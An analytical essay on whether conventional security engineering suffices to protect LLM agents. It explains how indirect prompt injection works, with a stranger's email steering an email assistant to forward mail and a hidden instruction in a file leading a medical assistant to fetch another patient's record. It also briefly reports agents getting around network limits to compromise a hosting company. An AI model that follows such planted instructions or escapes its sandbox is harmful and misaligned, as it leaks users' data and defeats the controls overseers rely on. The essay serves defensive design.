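# Whether conventional security engineering is enough for AI agents, and the risks that permission scoping leaves

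## The claim that ordinary security is enough, and the agents it concerns

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent can search a mailbox, edit files, run code or book a flight, and it can take many such steps without a person directing each one. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) defines an agent more briefly as models and tools running in a loop.

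Companies give AI agents access to email, customer records and source code, and security engineers disagree about how to protect that access. Some argue that conventional security measures are enough. Engineers have contained unreliable programs for decades by limiting what they can access, isolating them and checking what they try to do, and proponents of this view say the same measures leave a model able to do little harm even when an attacker steers it. Others accept those measures but still expect losses, because an agent can do damage with the access its job requires.

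### How a request becomes an action

In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff gives the example of a user who tells an email assistant to read today's mail and forward the operational messages to the user's chief of staff.

The assistant consists of a model and a harness, which is the ordinary program around the model. The harness sends the model one long text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. If the model's reply names a function and its inputs in an agreed format, the harness treats it as a tool call, a request to run that function. The harness runs the function with credentials it holds, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly. The harness then adds the retrieved messages to the text and sends everything back to the model. The model's next output may be another tool call, such as a request to forward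 one message to a particular address. The cycle ends when the model produces an answer for the user instead of another call.

So every action passes through conventional software, the harness, which can refuse it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, treats the harness as a natural point for checks and logging. But the mail goes into the same text as the user's instructions, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and security researchers call it indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads during its task. A stranger only has to send the user an email telling the assistant to forward the mailbox contents elsewhere. If the model follows that instruction, the harness receives well-formed tool calls and runs them with the user's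 credentials. Schulhoff adds that the assistant might also forward the right messages to the chief of staff, so that nothing looks wrong.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says he thinks it is dangerous to compare the two attacks, as engineers who know web security often do. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets a user's input as a command. A language model can't be given a similar guarantee, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text as data and train the model to treat it that way, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out.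 He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for the wrong party. He advises designing systems on the assumption that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call.

### The conventional toolkit

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder collected much of the relevant engineering into eight design principles. Least privilege gives each program and user only the access that the job requires. Complete mediation checks every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults refuse access unless a rule grants it, and separation of privilege requires two independent keys for a sensitive operation. Economy of mechanism keeps the protection mechanism small enough to inspect. The other three call for designs that do not depend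 on secrecy, as little shared machinery between users as possible, and protections that are easy to use correctly. None of these principles depends on the controlled program behaving well, which is the main reason to expect them to apply to language models.

For an agent, least privilege becomes permission scoping, which means limiting the agent's tools, data and destinations, ideally to what the current task needs. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* says that the pace of access decisions is what is new. A company may review its employees' access every quarter, whereas short-lived agents need a fresh decision for each task. A sandbox enforces part of the scope by running the agent's code in an isolated environment that can reach only certain files, programs and networks.

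Complete mediation requires a reference monitor, a component outside the model that checks each requested action against a policy of explicit rules on what the system permits. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical customer-support agent without one. The agent receives broad access at start-up and keeps relying on those cached access decisions. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can then use account functions that should have required a new check for each request.

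User-level access rights limit an agent to the data its user is allowed to see. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute want the company's existing access system to filter records before they reach the model, so that nobody can get the agent to reveal a record they could not open themselves. This works well against users who seek records they aren't allowed to see, but it does not protect the email assistant's user, who is entitled to read the whole mailbox and is the victim of the attack.

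The last conventional measure is human approval, where the harness holds an action until a person confirms it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it for high-stakes steps. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends it, but warns that users who click through the prompts may provide only an illusion of oversight.

### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest form of the claim is that these measures solve the problem. The software blog tianpan.co (2026) comes closest to this position. Its author classes prompt injection as a confused deputy problem, which operating systems "largely solved" almost forty years ago, and dismisses filtering for malicious text as endless work that brings no lasting progress. No security agency, AI laboratory or well-known researcher appears to defend the claim in this form.

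Some positions sound like the claim that ordinary security is enough but are weaker. In *Inheriting the Receipts*, the security consultancy TrustedSec tells companies that their existing controls need new scope rather than reinvention, which is advice about where to start, not a guarantee of the result. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, asks bug hunters to report the specific flaw, such as an agent's ability to send unauthorised email. He grants that prompt injection can be a vulnerability but thinks it is "almost never the root cause". Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replied that a weakness organisations have to live with is still a weakness. Thacker's relabelling helps when the agent doesn't need to send email, because the fix is then to remove the tool. For an assistant whose job is to send email, the difficulty becomes deciding which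 emails are unauthorised.

The middle version of the claim is that ordinary measures make the risk tolerable in most deployments, and Schulhoff is its clearest advocate. The weakest version is that these measures are necessary but not sufficient without further research. Fernandes, Jha and colleagues (2026) hold this view in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are close to it. The agencies want AI security handled within established cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. But they also say agents are harder to secure than traditional systems, and they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That restriction is hard to reconcile with any claim that the existing frameworks are enough.

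The security writer Bruce Schneier takes the most extreme position. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that "zero agentic AI systems" are secure against these attacks. He and Schulhoff can both be right, because Schneier is talking about security against an adversary and Schulhoff about how often an adversary matters.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay series, supports applying conventional security tools to AI, but not the strong claim that those tools are sufficient. Narayanan and Kapoor write that control techniques from cybersecurity and neighbouring fields, including least privilege and access controls, are "equally applicable to AI". But they are discussing the control of AI systems in general, and they argue that engineers have many options between trusting the model and having a person approve every action.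 They include new methods from AI safety research, such as language models that judge proposed actions. They also observe that when people outsource software, stating unambiguously what they want takes a surprisingly large part of the effort, and they expect such specification to become a bigger part of human work. That observation counts somewhat against the claim that conventional tools are sufficient.

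### Schulhoff's 99 per cent

Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a public competition that collected more than 600,000 attack prompts. His essay mainly criticises companies that sell guardrails, which are classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Vendors usually test a guardrail on a fixed list of prompts that people wrote to defeat other models. When he and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic let attackers adapt to the defence they faced, the defences broke. He advises most companies to stop worrying about manipulation of the model and follow classical security practice, because in "99% of cases" such manipulation will not hurt them.

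He reaches that figure through three kinds of deployment:

- A chatbot with no database and no tools can produce offensive or dangerous text, but the user could get the same text from a public model.
- A document-search system, which retrieves company documents and has a model answer from them, is safe if each user can retrieve only what that user may see.
- An agent that writes and runs code is safe if the code runs in a sandbox and has no access to external data.

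The 99 per cent figure is best read as an experienced practitioner's impression, since no count of deployments supports it. The reasoning behind it is stronger. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Each of Schulhoff's safe deployments lacks at least one of these if it matches his description, but real products may not match it. Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI* recounts how researchers at the security company Zenity analysed Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 and found that the results of a document search could trigger a new tool call, such as a web search. A buyer could easily have classed Copilot as a document search tool and missed this way for data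 to leave.

Schulhoff names the email assistant as the place where real concerns begin, since it has all three properties by design. He also insists, in the same essay, that AI security is "a really different problem from classical security". Software engineers who patch a bug can be almost certain that it is gone, and engineers who retrain a model against an attack can be almost certain that it is not. This is compatible with his advice to rely on classical measures: because nobody can repair the model, the protection has to sit somewhere else. (He has withdrawn one part of the essay, his account of a defence called CaMeL.)

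### The model as an untrusted component

Fernandes and colleagues turn that conclusion into a general design rule. They want agent builders to treat the model as potentially hostile and enforce the rules regardless, as an operating system does with any process. Their security argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves. A forbidden action should fail whether it came from an injected email, a mistake or a model pursuing its own aim, and an attempt that the reference monitor blocks is not a violation. Security then depends on the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly: the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor.

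Five principles follow. Two of them, least privilege and complete mediation, come directly from the older security tradition. Tamper resistance protects the trusted computing base from modification by the components it controls. Secure information flow limits where data may go after a program has legitimately read it. The fifth, called the human weak link, is that designers should allow for users who approve prompts they do not understand and administrators who write policies that are too loose.

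The authors then sort eleven real attacks on agent products by the security principles each one violated. Their table marks least privilege in six of the attacks and secure information flow in all eleven. (The write-up of a seventh attack, on ChatGPT's memory feature, also blames excess privilege.) If the sorting is right, tighter access alone would not have stopped several of these attacks. The authors chose the cases and analyzed them in retrospect, so the exercise shows that each attack violated some principle, but not that an engineer could have written a rule in advance that blocked the attack and still let the product work. The authors do not claim to have settled that question. They list three unsolved problems: separating instructions from data, deriving a verifiable policy from a request in ordinary language, and tracking data through a model that mixes all its inputs.

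Fernandes and colleagues also address the objection that a capable enough agent will break out of any confinement. OpenAI's agents got around their network limits and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no outside attacker directing them. They trace this to a shared package service that could make internet requests on the agents' behalf, which let some traffic bypass mediation. That diagnosis is fair, but it implies that complete mediation is hard to build even for a leading AI company.

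The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest, since both call for limits outside the model. Schulhoff wants an AI researcher on the team because the model is unlike other software. Fernandes and colleagues want agent security treated as a branch of computer security, because the system around the model is like other software. They disagree about how much still has to be invented, mostly because Schulhoff is advising the average company, while Fernandes and colleagues have in mind agents with broad and changing tasks.

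### What scoping does for the email assistant

Suppose the developer now applies the toolkit to the assistant, one limit at a time, and a stranger's email carries injected instructions.

| Limit | Danger it removes | Danger that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tool for deleting mail | Destruction of messages | Forwarding of any message to anyone |
| No code execution or file access | Malware, theft of stored files and passwords | Forwarding of any message to anyone |
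| Access to today's mail only | Leak of the older archive | Leak of whatever arrived today |
| Forwarding only to the chief of staff | Forwarding to the attacker's address | Wrong or planted messages reaching the chief of staff |
| User approves each forward | Forwards the user recognises as wrong | Forwards the user approves without reading |

The first two limits eliminate the worst outcomes without interfering with the task, which never needed those powers. This is the strongest part of the case for conventional security. The fourth limit, which the Frontier Model Forum recommends for this kind of attack, also blocks the obvious theft as long as the assistant has no other way to send data out.

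The restriction works here because the request names a single recipient. If the user had asked the assistant to reply to everyone who needs an answer, the addresses would have come from the mail itself, including the stranger's. Even with one fixed recipient, the model still decides which messages count as operational. It might forward a confidential letter about the chief of staff's own salary. It might also forward an outsider's fake payment request that reads like routine business, and the chief of staff would receive it as a forward from the boss. Both actions use the permitted tool, data and address, so a monitor that checks only those things will let them through.

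David C endorses a stricter rule, under which a model processing information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. A stranger who writes to the user has no right to forward the user's mail, so an assistant that has read the stranger's message would lose that right too. The rule stops the attack, but it also stops the assistant from doing its job on any day when a stranger has written. Zenity Labs, whose parent company sells agent security, reports that only such hard limits held off its own attack team. It also reports that AI vendors, under market pressure, have been removing these limits one by one because they make agents less useful.

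## Theory of the confused deputy, and why correct permissions do not remove it

Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988, in *The Confused Deputy*, from an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. What fixed Hardy's system also fixes some agents, but not the email assistant. This counts against the view, published on the blog tianpan.co, that prompt injection is the same problem and is largely solved.

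### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler that the company kept in a system directory called SYSX, and could name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare wanted statistics on which language features people used, so its engineers had the compiler record them in a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.

The billing records were also in SYSX. One customer learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to open that file because it had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

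Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote debugging output had been correct until the engineers added the licence for a different purpose. Making the compiler refuse all file names in SYSX would have blocked people entitled to write there. Refusing only the billing file would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed. Changing the operating system's rules was no better, because each new permission opened holes in secure programs and each new restriction broke working ones. The rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen ANDs and ORs.

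He attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler select which authority to use before opening a file. If it selected the customer's authority, a request to open the billing file would fail, as it should. But some programs needed more than two kinds of authority, and some of those kinds did not concern files.

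Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of typing its name. A customer who can't write to the billing file has no capability for it, so the attack can't start.

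In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, Miller (2026) posted a chatbot's explanation of the term to a mailing list for capability designers. Alan Karp, who works on AI agent safety, replied with a shorter definition, that a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". He added that least privilege has nothing to do with the problem. Even if the compiler had had exactly the permissions it needed, with access only to the statistics file, a customer could still have typed that file's name and destroyed the statistics. Karp's claim sounds too strong because this restriction would have protected the billing records.

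### An agent with more access than its user

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal definition. Let R be the access relation, the set of pairs (x, y) in which x has permission to access or influence y. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target for an authenticated user and

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

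In one example, a user asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The user has no access to the human resources database, but the agent does because it also performs administrative tasks. If the database checks only whether the agent has access, the query runs and the user sees the salaries.

The fix is to check the pair (user, database) instead. If the harness opens the database with the user's own credentials, the query fails no matter what the model has read.

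Quarkslab, a security auditing company, built a small medical assistant to demonstrate this. The tool that fetched records took a patient number from the model and returned the matching record, so a logged-in patient could read someone else's history by asking for it. Quarkslab then changed the model's standing instructions so that it should serve only the logged-in patient. The direct request failed, but the model still fetched the other record after reading a file, presented as a medical study, that contained a hidden instruction to do so. A check inside the tool that compared the requested number with the logged-in patient's solved the problem. An even shorter fix is to have the tool read the patient number from the login session instead of taking it from the model. With the tool fixed, the hidden instruction failed even under the original, weaker standing instructions. A home-made demonstration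 with one small model is weak evidence of how often models follow such text, but the fix doesn't depend on how often they do.

Running everything with the user's rights isn't always possible. Hardy's compiler had to write statistics that customers shouldn't be able to change, and an agent may have to write to an audit log that its user can't edit. The developer must then decide whose authority applies to each access. Karp also warns that a deputy may break policy or even the law by learning what permissions a requester has, and gives the US health privacy law HIPAA as an example. But these are familiar engineering problems, so the claim that ordinary security is enough is correct for agents with more access than their users.

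### An agent with exactly the user's access

Now suppose the developer of the email assistant has done all this, and the assistant has the user's rights and no others. Write "reading" for reading the user's mailbox, "sending" for sending mail in the user's name, and "delivery" for putting a new message in the mailbox. The relevant part of the access relation is

R = {(user, reading), (user, sending), (assistant, reading), (assistant, sending), (stranger, delivery)}.

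A stranger sends the assistant a message telling it to forward a contract to an outside address. The stranger is allowed to deliver the message because (stranger, delivery) ∈ R. The assistant is allowed to open it because (assistant, reading) and (user, reading) are both in R. The assistant then asks to forward the contract, which is also allowed because (assistant, sending) and (user, sending) are in R. Every check passes, including the check on the user's own rights that protected the salary database. Siu and colleagues' definition doesn't apply, because it requires a user who lacks access.

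Under a further condition, data isolation, R must also permit data from a given source to go to a given destination. This stops the forward if the chief of staff is the only permitted recipient. If the user may write to anyone, as most people may, the forward passes this check as well.

If the stranger takes the user's place in the definition, this is a confused deputy attack in Hardy's sense, because (stranger, sending) ∉ R while (assistant, sending) ∈ R. But the harness has no basis for making that substitution, since it receives a tool call from the user's session and the call does not record whose words led to it.

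Siu and colleagues therefore define indirect prompt injection separately, as occurring when an instruction from an unauthenticated source helps cause an action that does not serve the user's objective. They need both conditions because users often want an agent to follow outside text. Someone who asks a cooking assistant to follow a recipe from a website wants it to obey the line about oven temperature. To test the conditions, a system would have to determine which inputs caused the action, where those inputs came from and whether the action serves the task. Siu and colleagues treat the functions that would determine these things as ideals, which real defences approximate with heuristics or another model.

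Their combined formula depends heavily on judging an action's purpose. It counts an action as secure only if the action serves the user's objective and meets a condition on sources, which holds if the source is authenticated *or* the action serves the objective. The condition on sources therefore adds nothing, because any action that serves the objective meets it. This conflicts with one of their own examples, in which text on a recipe site tells the agent which of the user's payment methods to use. They call that a violation even though the purchase serves the task, but the formula would allow it. They could repair the formula, but not with a rule about sources alone, because that would also forbid the agent from using the site's oven temperature. The repair requires judging what the user wanted, and R contains no information about that.

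### Why nobody can repair the model as Tymshare repaired the compiler

Tymshare could change the compiler so that each request to open a file specified whose authority it used. David C's contrast with SQL injection, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, implies that nobody can make the equivalent change to a language model, because it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. In his example, a recruitment system asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements, and hidden text in the CV tells the model to approve the candidate. A passage that Willison (2025) posted on his blog similarly argues that nothing in the model marks one token as more privileged than another, so an attacker can include the delimiters meant to separate data from instructions, or claim a higher priority.

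David C calls models "inherently confusable" because they don't distinguish instructions from data. He argues that engineers can cure a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, so a model may be a bad choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. Elsewhere in the article he is more cautious and writes only of "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection. The argument supports the cautious wording, because the missing distinction explains why present defences let some attacks through but doesn't prove that no future architecture could have one. The difference between the two claims hardly matters to a company deploying an agent today.

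### What capabilities can and cannot do

Capabilities might still help, depending on who chooses the object they give access to. A model that follows the wrong instruction does no harm if it has nothing dangerous to use.

Capabilities work well when trusted code chooses which ones to grant. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* give a modern version of Hardy's compiler, in which a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the open file instead of its name. For email, the user would select a message and a recipient on screen, and the harness would then give the model a capability to forward that message to that person. A stranger's text might still corrupt the covering note, but it couldn't send the message to someone else.

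Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security vendor's proposal, applies the idea to files. An agent summarising first-quarter reports receives a capability to read that folder for five minutes. A planted instruction to delete all files fails because the agent has no capability to delete. The agent asks for the capability, and the server grants as much of the request as its policy allows. This is safe only if the agent asks before it reads anything a stranger wrote, or if the policy is strict enough for the server to refuse a bad request.

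Capabilities stop helping when the model uses untrusted text to choose which object to act on. An assistant that has to reply to everyone who needs an answer must hold capabilities to read every message and write to any correspondent. A stranger can then send a message that influences which of these capabilities the model uses, without having to supply one.

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that capabilities do not prevent all confused deputy attacks in ordinary programs. They modelled a small programming language in which an attacker's code runs alongside privileged code. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if, for every memory location the attacker wants to change, either the attacker cannot affect what ends up there or the attacker could have written the same value directly. Capabilities prevent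 attacks in which the attacker has to supply the reference to the location, as Hardy's customer did, but not attacks in which the privileged code already has the reference. In one counterexample, privileged code copies a value from a location the attacker controls into one the attacker cannot write to. In another, it writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker sets.

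Rajani and colleagues also found conditions under which capabilities stop every confused deputy attack. Roughly, privileged code must never start out with a reference that the attacker would want to exploit. They concede that this makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Their proof covers unauthorised writing, not the leaking of secrets, and does not involve a language model. But an email assistant that picks its own recipients has the same structure as their counterexamples, since it already holds the capability to send email and a stranger influences how it uses that capability.

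The best reply from defenders of capabilities came after Karp (2026), in *Confused deputy*, asked whether anyone had proved capability systems immune to the problem. William Leslie answered that a designer can always build a bad deputy, for instance one that keeps its capabilities in a table and lets the client pick from it. If the deputy uses only capabilities that the client supplies, the client must already have authority over whatever it supplies. On this view, the fault lies in the email assistant's design, which lets strangers pick from the user's table. Mark Miller, who coined the term "ocap" for object capabilities, agreed that a deputy is safe if clients can name objects to it only by passing capabilities. But he called this restriction so severe that many normal deputies would not satisfy it, though he added that most of those are not vulnerable anyway.

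That reassurance probably doesn't carry over to agents. In a normal deputy, a programmer has decided in advance how a client's input can affect what the program does, whereas an agent decides this each time from whatever text it has read. The defenders are right that a designer can take the choice away from the model, and the designer should do so when the task has a known recipient. But a user who wants the assistant to work out who needs an answer is asking the model to make that choice.

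Rajani and colleagues propose a different mechanism, provenance tracking, which labels each value with the least trusted party that influenced it and refuses to write a low-trust value to a protected location. If the labels also cover influence through a program's branches, as in the example with 41 and 42, this stops every confused deputy attack in their programming language. But a language model mixes all its inputs, so applying the rule strictly would put the stranger's label on everything the assistant writes after opening the stranger's message. That leads back to David C's advice to drop the model's privileges to those of the text's author. Miller raised the same problem in *Capabilities and prompt injection*, a thread started by Karp (2025). After a quick look at a description of CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind, he said that what it calls capabilities sounded like this kind of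 labelling. He thought the labelling could be very valuable but fell short of the hard guarantees its designers claimed. He thought full control of information flow would give those guarantees but reject too much correct code.

### Frameworks that treat having a tool as permission to use it

SQL injection is now rare in websites because developers got better defaults after a decade of breaches. David C warns that prompt injection could cause a similar wave of breaches before agents get similar protection. The defaults that matter for agents are mostly those of frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build a harness.

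In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of three agent toolkits in June: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which lets agents work with a payment service. ("Capability" in the title means a tool the agent has, not Hardy's kind of reference.) By default, none of the three has a check on the specific values in a tool call that can block the call before it takes effect. LangChain looks up the requested tool by name, usually checks that the inputs have the right format, and runs it, so an attacker's account number in the right format would pass. LlamaIndex also runs any tool whose name it recognises. Stripe's toolkit restricts the kinds of action available and what the access key can do, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

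Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a mock shop and a fixed tool call that changed the shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change, but Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, blocked it because the account was not on the operator's list of verified accounts. ScopeGate allows a call only if the policy lists the tool, every restricted value is on its list of allowed values, any payment is below a ceiling, and any action that needs a key to prevent accidental repetition has one.

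None of 48 prepared attempts to bypass ScopeGate succeeded. In a further test, an attacking model saw the reason for each refusal and could adapt over 40 rounds. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, all of which failed. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to show how often it would wrongly refuse one. An earlier prototype had accepted a payment whose amount was NaN, the value computers use for "not a number", so even a short reference monitor can contain a serious bug.

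The paper also summarises tests of how often 27 models attempt an unauthorised call when the planted request looks like part of the task. The average attempt rate was 60.3 per cent for twelve cheaper models and 18.9 per cent for fifteen flagship models. Rates ranged from 0 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100 per cent for GPT-4o mini. The tests counted attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the averages.

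Mellafe Zuvic, an independent author working alone, wrote both the control and its tests, so the zeros need outside confirmation. The finding about defaults is firmer because anyone can read the code, and *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) independently reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph. But the finding about defaults covers only what happens when a developer adds nothing, not how many products go into use that way or what checks Stripe's own servers perform.

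The payout attack also shows that finer permissions can stop some attacks on an agent that has exactly its user's rights. The shop owner may change the payout account, so a check on the owner's rights passes, but a check on the account number stops the theft. The second check works because somebody could list the right accounts beforehand. Mellafe Zuvic insists that this list must never come from a model's output, since text that corrupts the call could also corrupt the list. Nobody can write a similar list for the email assistant, because nobody knows in advance who will need a reply.

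### How authority spreads between agents

A single agent accumulates authority when it connects to several services. Semgrep describes an agent connected to servers for files, databases, email and shell commands. The agent has the combined authority of all four, so an instruction planted in an email can lead to a shell command. OAuth, the usual login standard, establishes whether the user may use a server, but not whether an operation that began with an email should have access to the shell.

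Delegation adds a second way for authority to spread. Suppose agent A gives part of its task to agent B. If A passes on its own credential unchanged, B can do everything A can, however small its part of the task. If B also has its own credentials, A can use B to do things it could not do itself. For some target, (A, target) ∉ R but (B, target) ∈ R, as in the salary database example, with an agent in place of the employee. Researchers have reported an attack of roughly this kind on ServiceNow's agents. Checking B's actions against the original user's rights fixes this, provided the request includes the user's identity. This check doesn't stop a stranger's instruction that A has taken in and reworded. B receives that instruction as an ordinary request from A, with no sign that it came from a stranger, unless a control outside the models tracks it, as research systems such as SEAgent attempt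 to do.

The conventional answer is attenuation, where each step of delegation can narrow authority but never widen it. If the user grants permissions P₀ and successive delegations pass on P₁, P₂ and so on, then P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ …. Dantuluri and Sundi looked for attenuation in four widely used systems. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. The three frameworks had no built-in limits on delegated authority. The protocol ties each credential to one server but doesn't narrow the credential's permissions when one agent delegates to another.

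Their remedy is a broker that issues a new credential at every step. The credential covers only the sub-task, expires soon and works only for the agent that received it. They compared the broker with a shared credential in 2,000 random scenarios, in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. With the shared credential a hijacked sub-agent could perform all 8,100. With the broker it could perform 1.5 on average. Most of that gap follows from the set-up, since the shared credential opened everything by design and 1.5 was simply the average size of the delegated task. The more useful result is that a hijacked sub-agent's reach stays the same when the company adds more tools. (Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles.)

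Dantuluri and Sundi also report that the broker blocks the confused deputy, which they define as an agent manipulated into using its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. But the broker can block an attack only if it needs permissions the sub-agent lacks. A sub-agent allowed to forward today's mail to any correspondent can forward it to the stranger without exceeding its permissions. Attenuation also guarantees only that B gets no more permissions than A had. If A's model has read the stranger's message before choosing which permissions to pass on, it may pass on the ones the stranger needs.

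## Theory and tests of data leaking through allowed channels

A file permission determines whether an agent may read a file, but not where it may send the contents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of an agent that needs an API key, which is a password for programs, to deploy software. The owner has to give the agent the key but wants it sent only to the deployment server. A list of readable files can't express that restriction.

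An email assistant that is allowed to read contracts and write to strangers can also leak data through an allowed channel. An allowed channel is a route out of the system that the policy permits, such as email to a colleague or requests to an approved website.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, which he called a service, on confidential data. The operating system can stop the service from reading anything the customer hasn't granted. But the service can still pass the granted data to the service's owner, usually without the customer finding out. A service that does its job badly is easier to detect because it leaves wrong results as evidence.

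With an email assistant, the user is the customer and the model is the service. Any stranger whose instructions the model follows takes the place of the service's owner, because the stranger would receive the leaked data.

Lampson sorted the ways out into three kinds:

- Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service has to deliver, such as its bill. A dishonest service could encode data in the amount it charges.
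- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load the service puts on the machine, which another program can measure.

His rules for confinement require that the service keep no memory from one call to the next, and that any program it calls be either trustworthy or confined as well. For legitimate and covert channels he added a rule called masking, under which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate it from published prices. Masking an email assistant's messages would require the user to decide the wording, recipient and timing of each one, so the assistant would save little work.

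Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take far more. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that system designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but covert channels only with an unreasonable loss. For agents, the legitimate channels are probably harder to close, because a letter doesn't follow a formula as a bill does.

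### Labels and the check at the exit

Information-flow control is the usual technical answer. The system labels data by origin or secrecy, carries the labels along as programs use the data, and checks them where data would leave. In *APPA* (2026), a design for agents, a label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people authorised to read the data and t is the level of trust in its source. Data made from two sources must respect the restrictions on both, so only people cleared for both may read it, and it is only as trustworthy as the worse source:

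(R₁, t₁) combined with (R₂, t₂) gives (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂)).

Suppose the email assistant reads a contract and then the stranger's message asking for it.

- Contract: ({user, chief of staff}, trusted)
- Stranger's message: ({user, chief of staff, stranger}, suspicious)
- Anything the model writes next: ({user, chief of staff}, suspicious)

When the model tries to forward the contract to the stranger, the reference monitor compares the recipient with R and blocks the request, whether or not the stranger's wording fooled the model. This improves on the access rules, which allowed the forward whenever the user was free to write to anyone, because the monitor can block it without a ban on writing to strangers.

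The trust level guards against a danger that the check on readers misses. That check would let the assistant forward a stranger's fake payment request to the chief of staff. *APPA* also lets a tool require a minimum trust level. Requiring "trusted" for the forwarding tool blocks the fake request, but it also blocks every genuine message the assistant tries to forward after opening the stranger's mail.

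If the stranger instead asks for an appointment, the assistant reads the user's calendar, which is labelled ({user, chief of staff}, trusted), and drafts "Tuesday at three". The draft inherits the calendar's list of permitted readers. The stranger isn't on that list, so the monitor blocks the reply even though the user wanted it sent.

### Why everything ends up secret and untrusted

In an ordinary program, engineers can often trace which variables influenced an output, so a reply built from the calendar need not carry the contract's label just because the program also opened the contract. Because a language model mixes its inputs, the safe assumption is that all of them influenced every sentence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which describes a system called FIDES, therefore gives each response the labels of every message and tool description in the input. This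 rule never misses a flow, but its designers acknowledge that it may be too conservative.

In a real mailbox, this happens quickly. A letter from the lawyer can be read by {user, lawyer}, and one from the bank by {user, bank}. Once the assistant has opened both, the intersection of the two sets is {user}, so the assistant can reply to neither sender. Opening one message from a stranger also lowers the trust level, and both restrictions last until the assistant starts again with an empty context. Fernandes and colleagues call this label explosion in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, though the older name is label creep.

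Splitting the work among several agents helps somewhat, since an agent that never receives the contract never acquires its label. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulation without a language model. They generated 1,000 artificial tasks of 20 tool calls each and spread the calls over five agents. Some calls introduced a secret label, which attached permanently to any agent that received the output. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced the secret label or ran under it.

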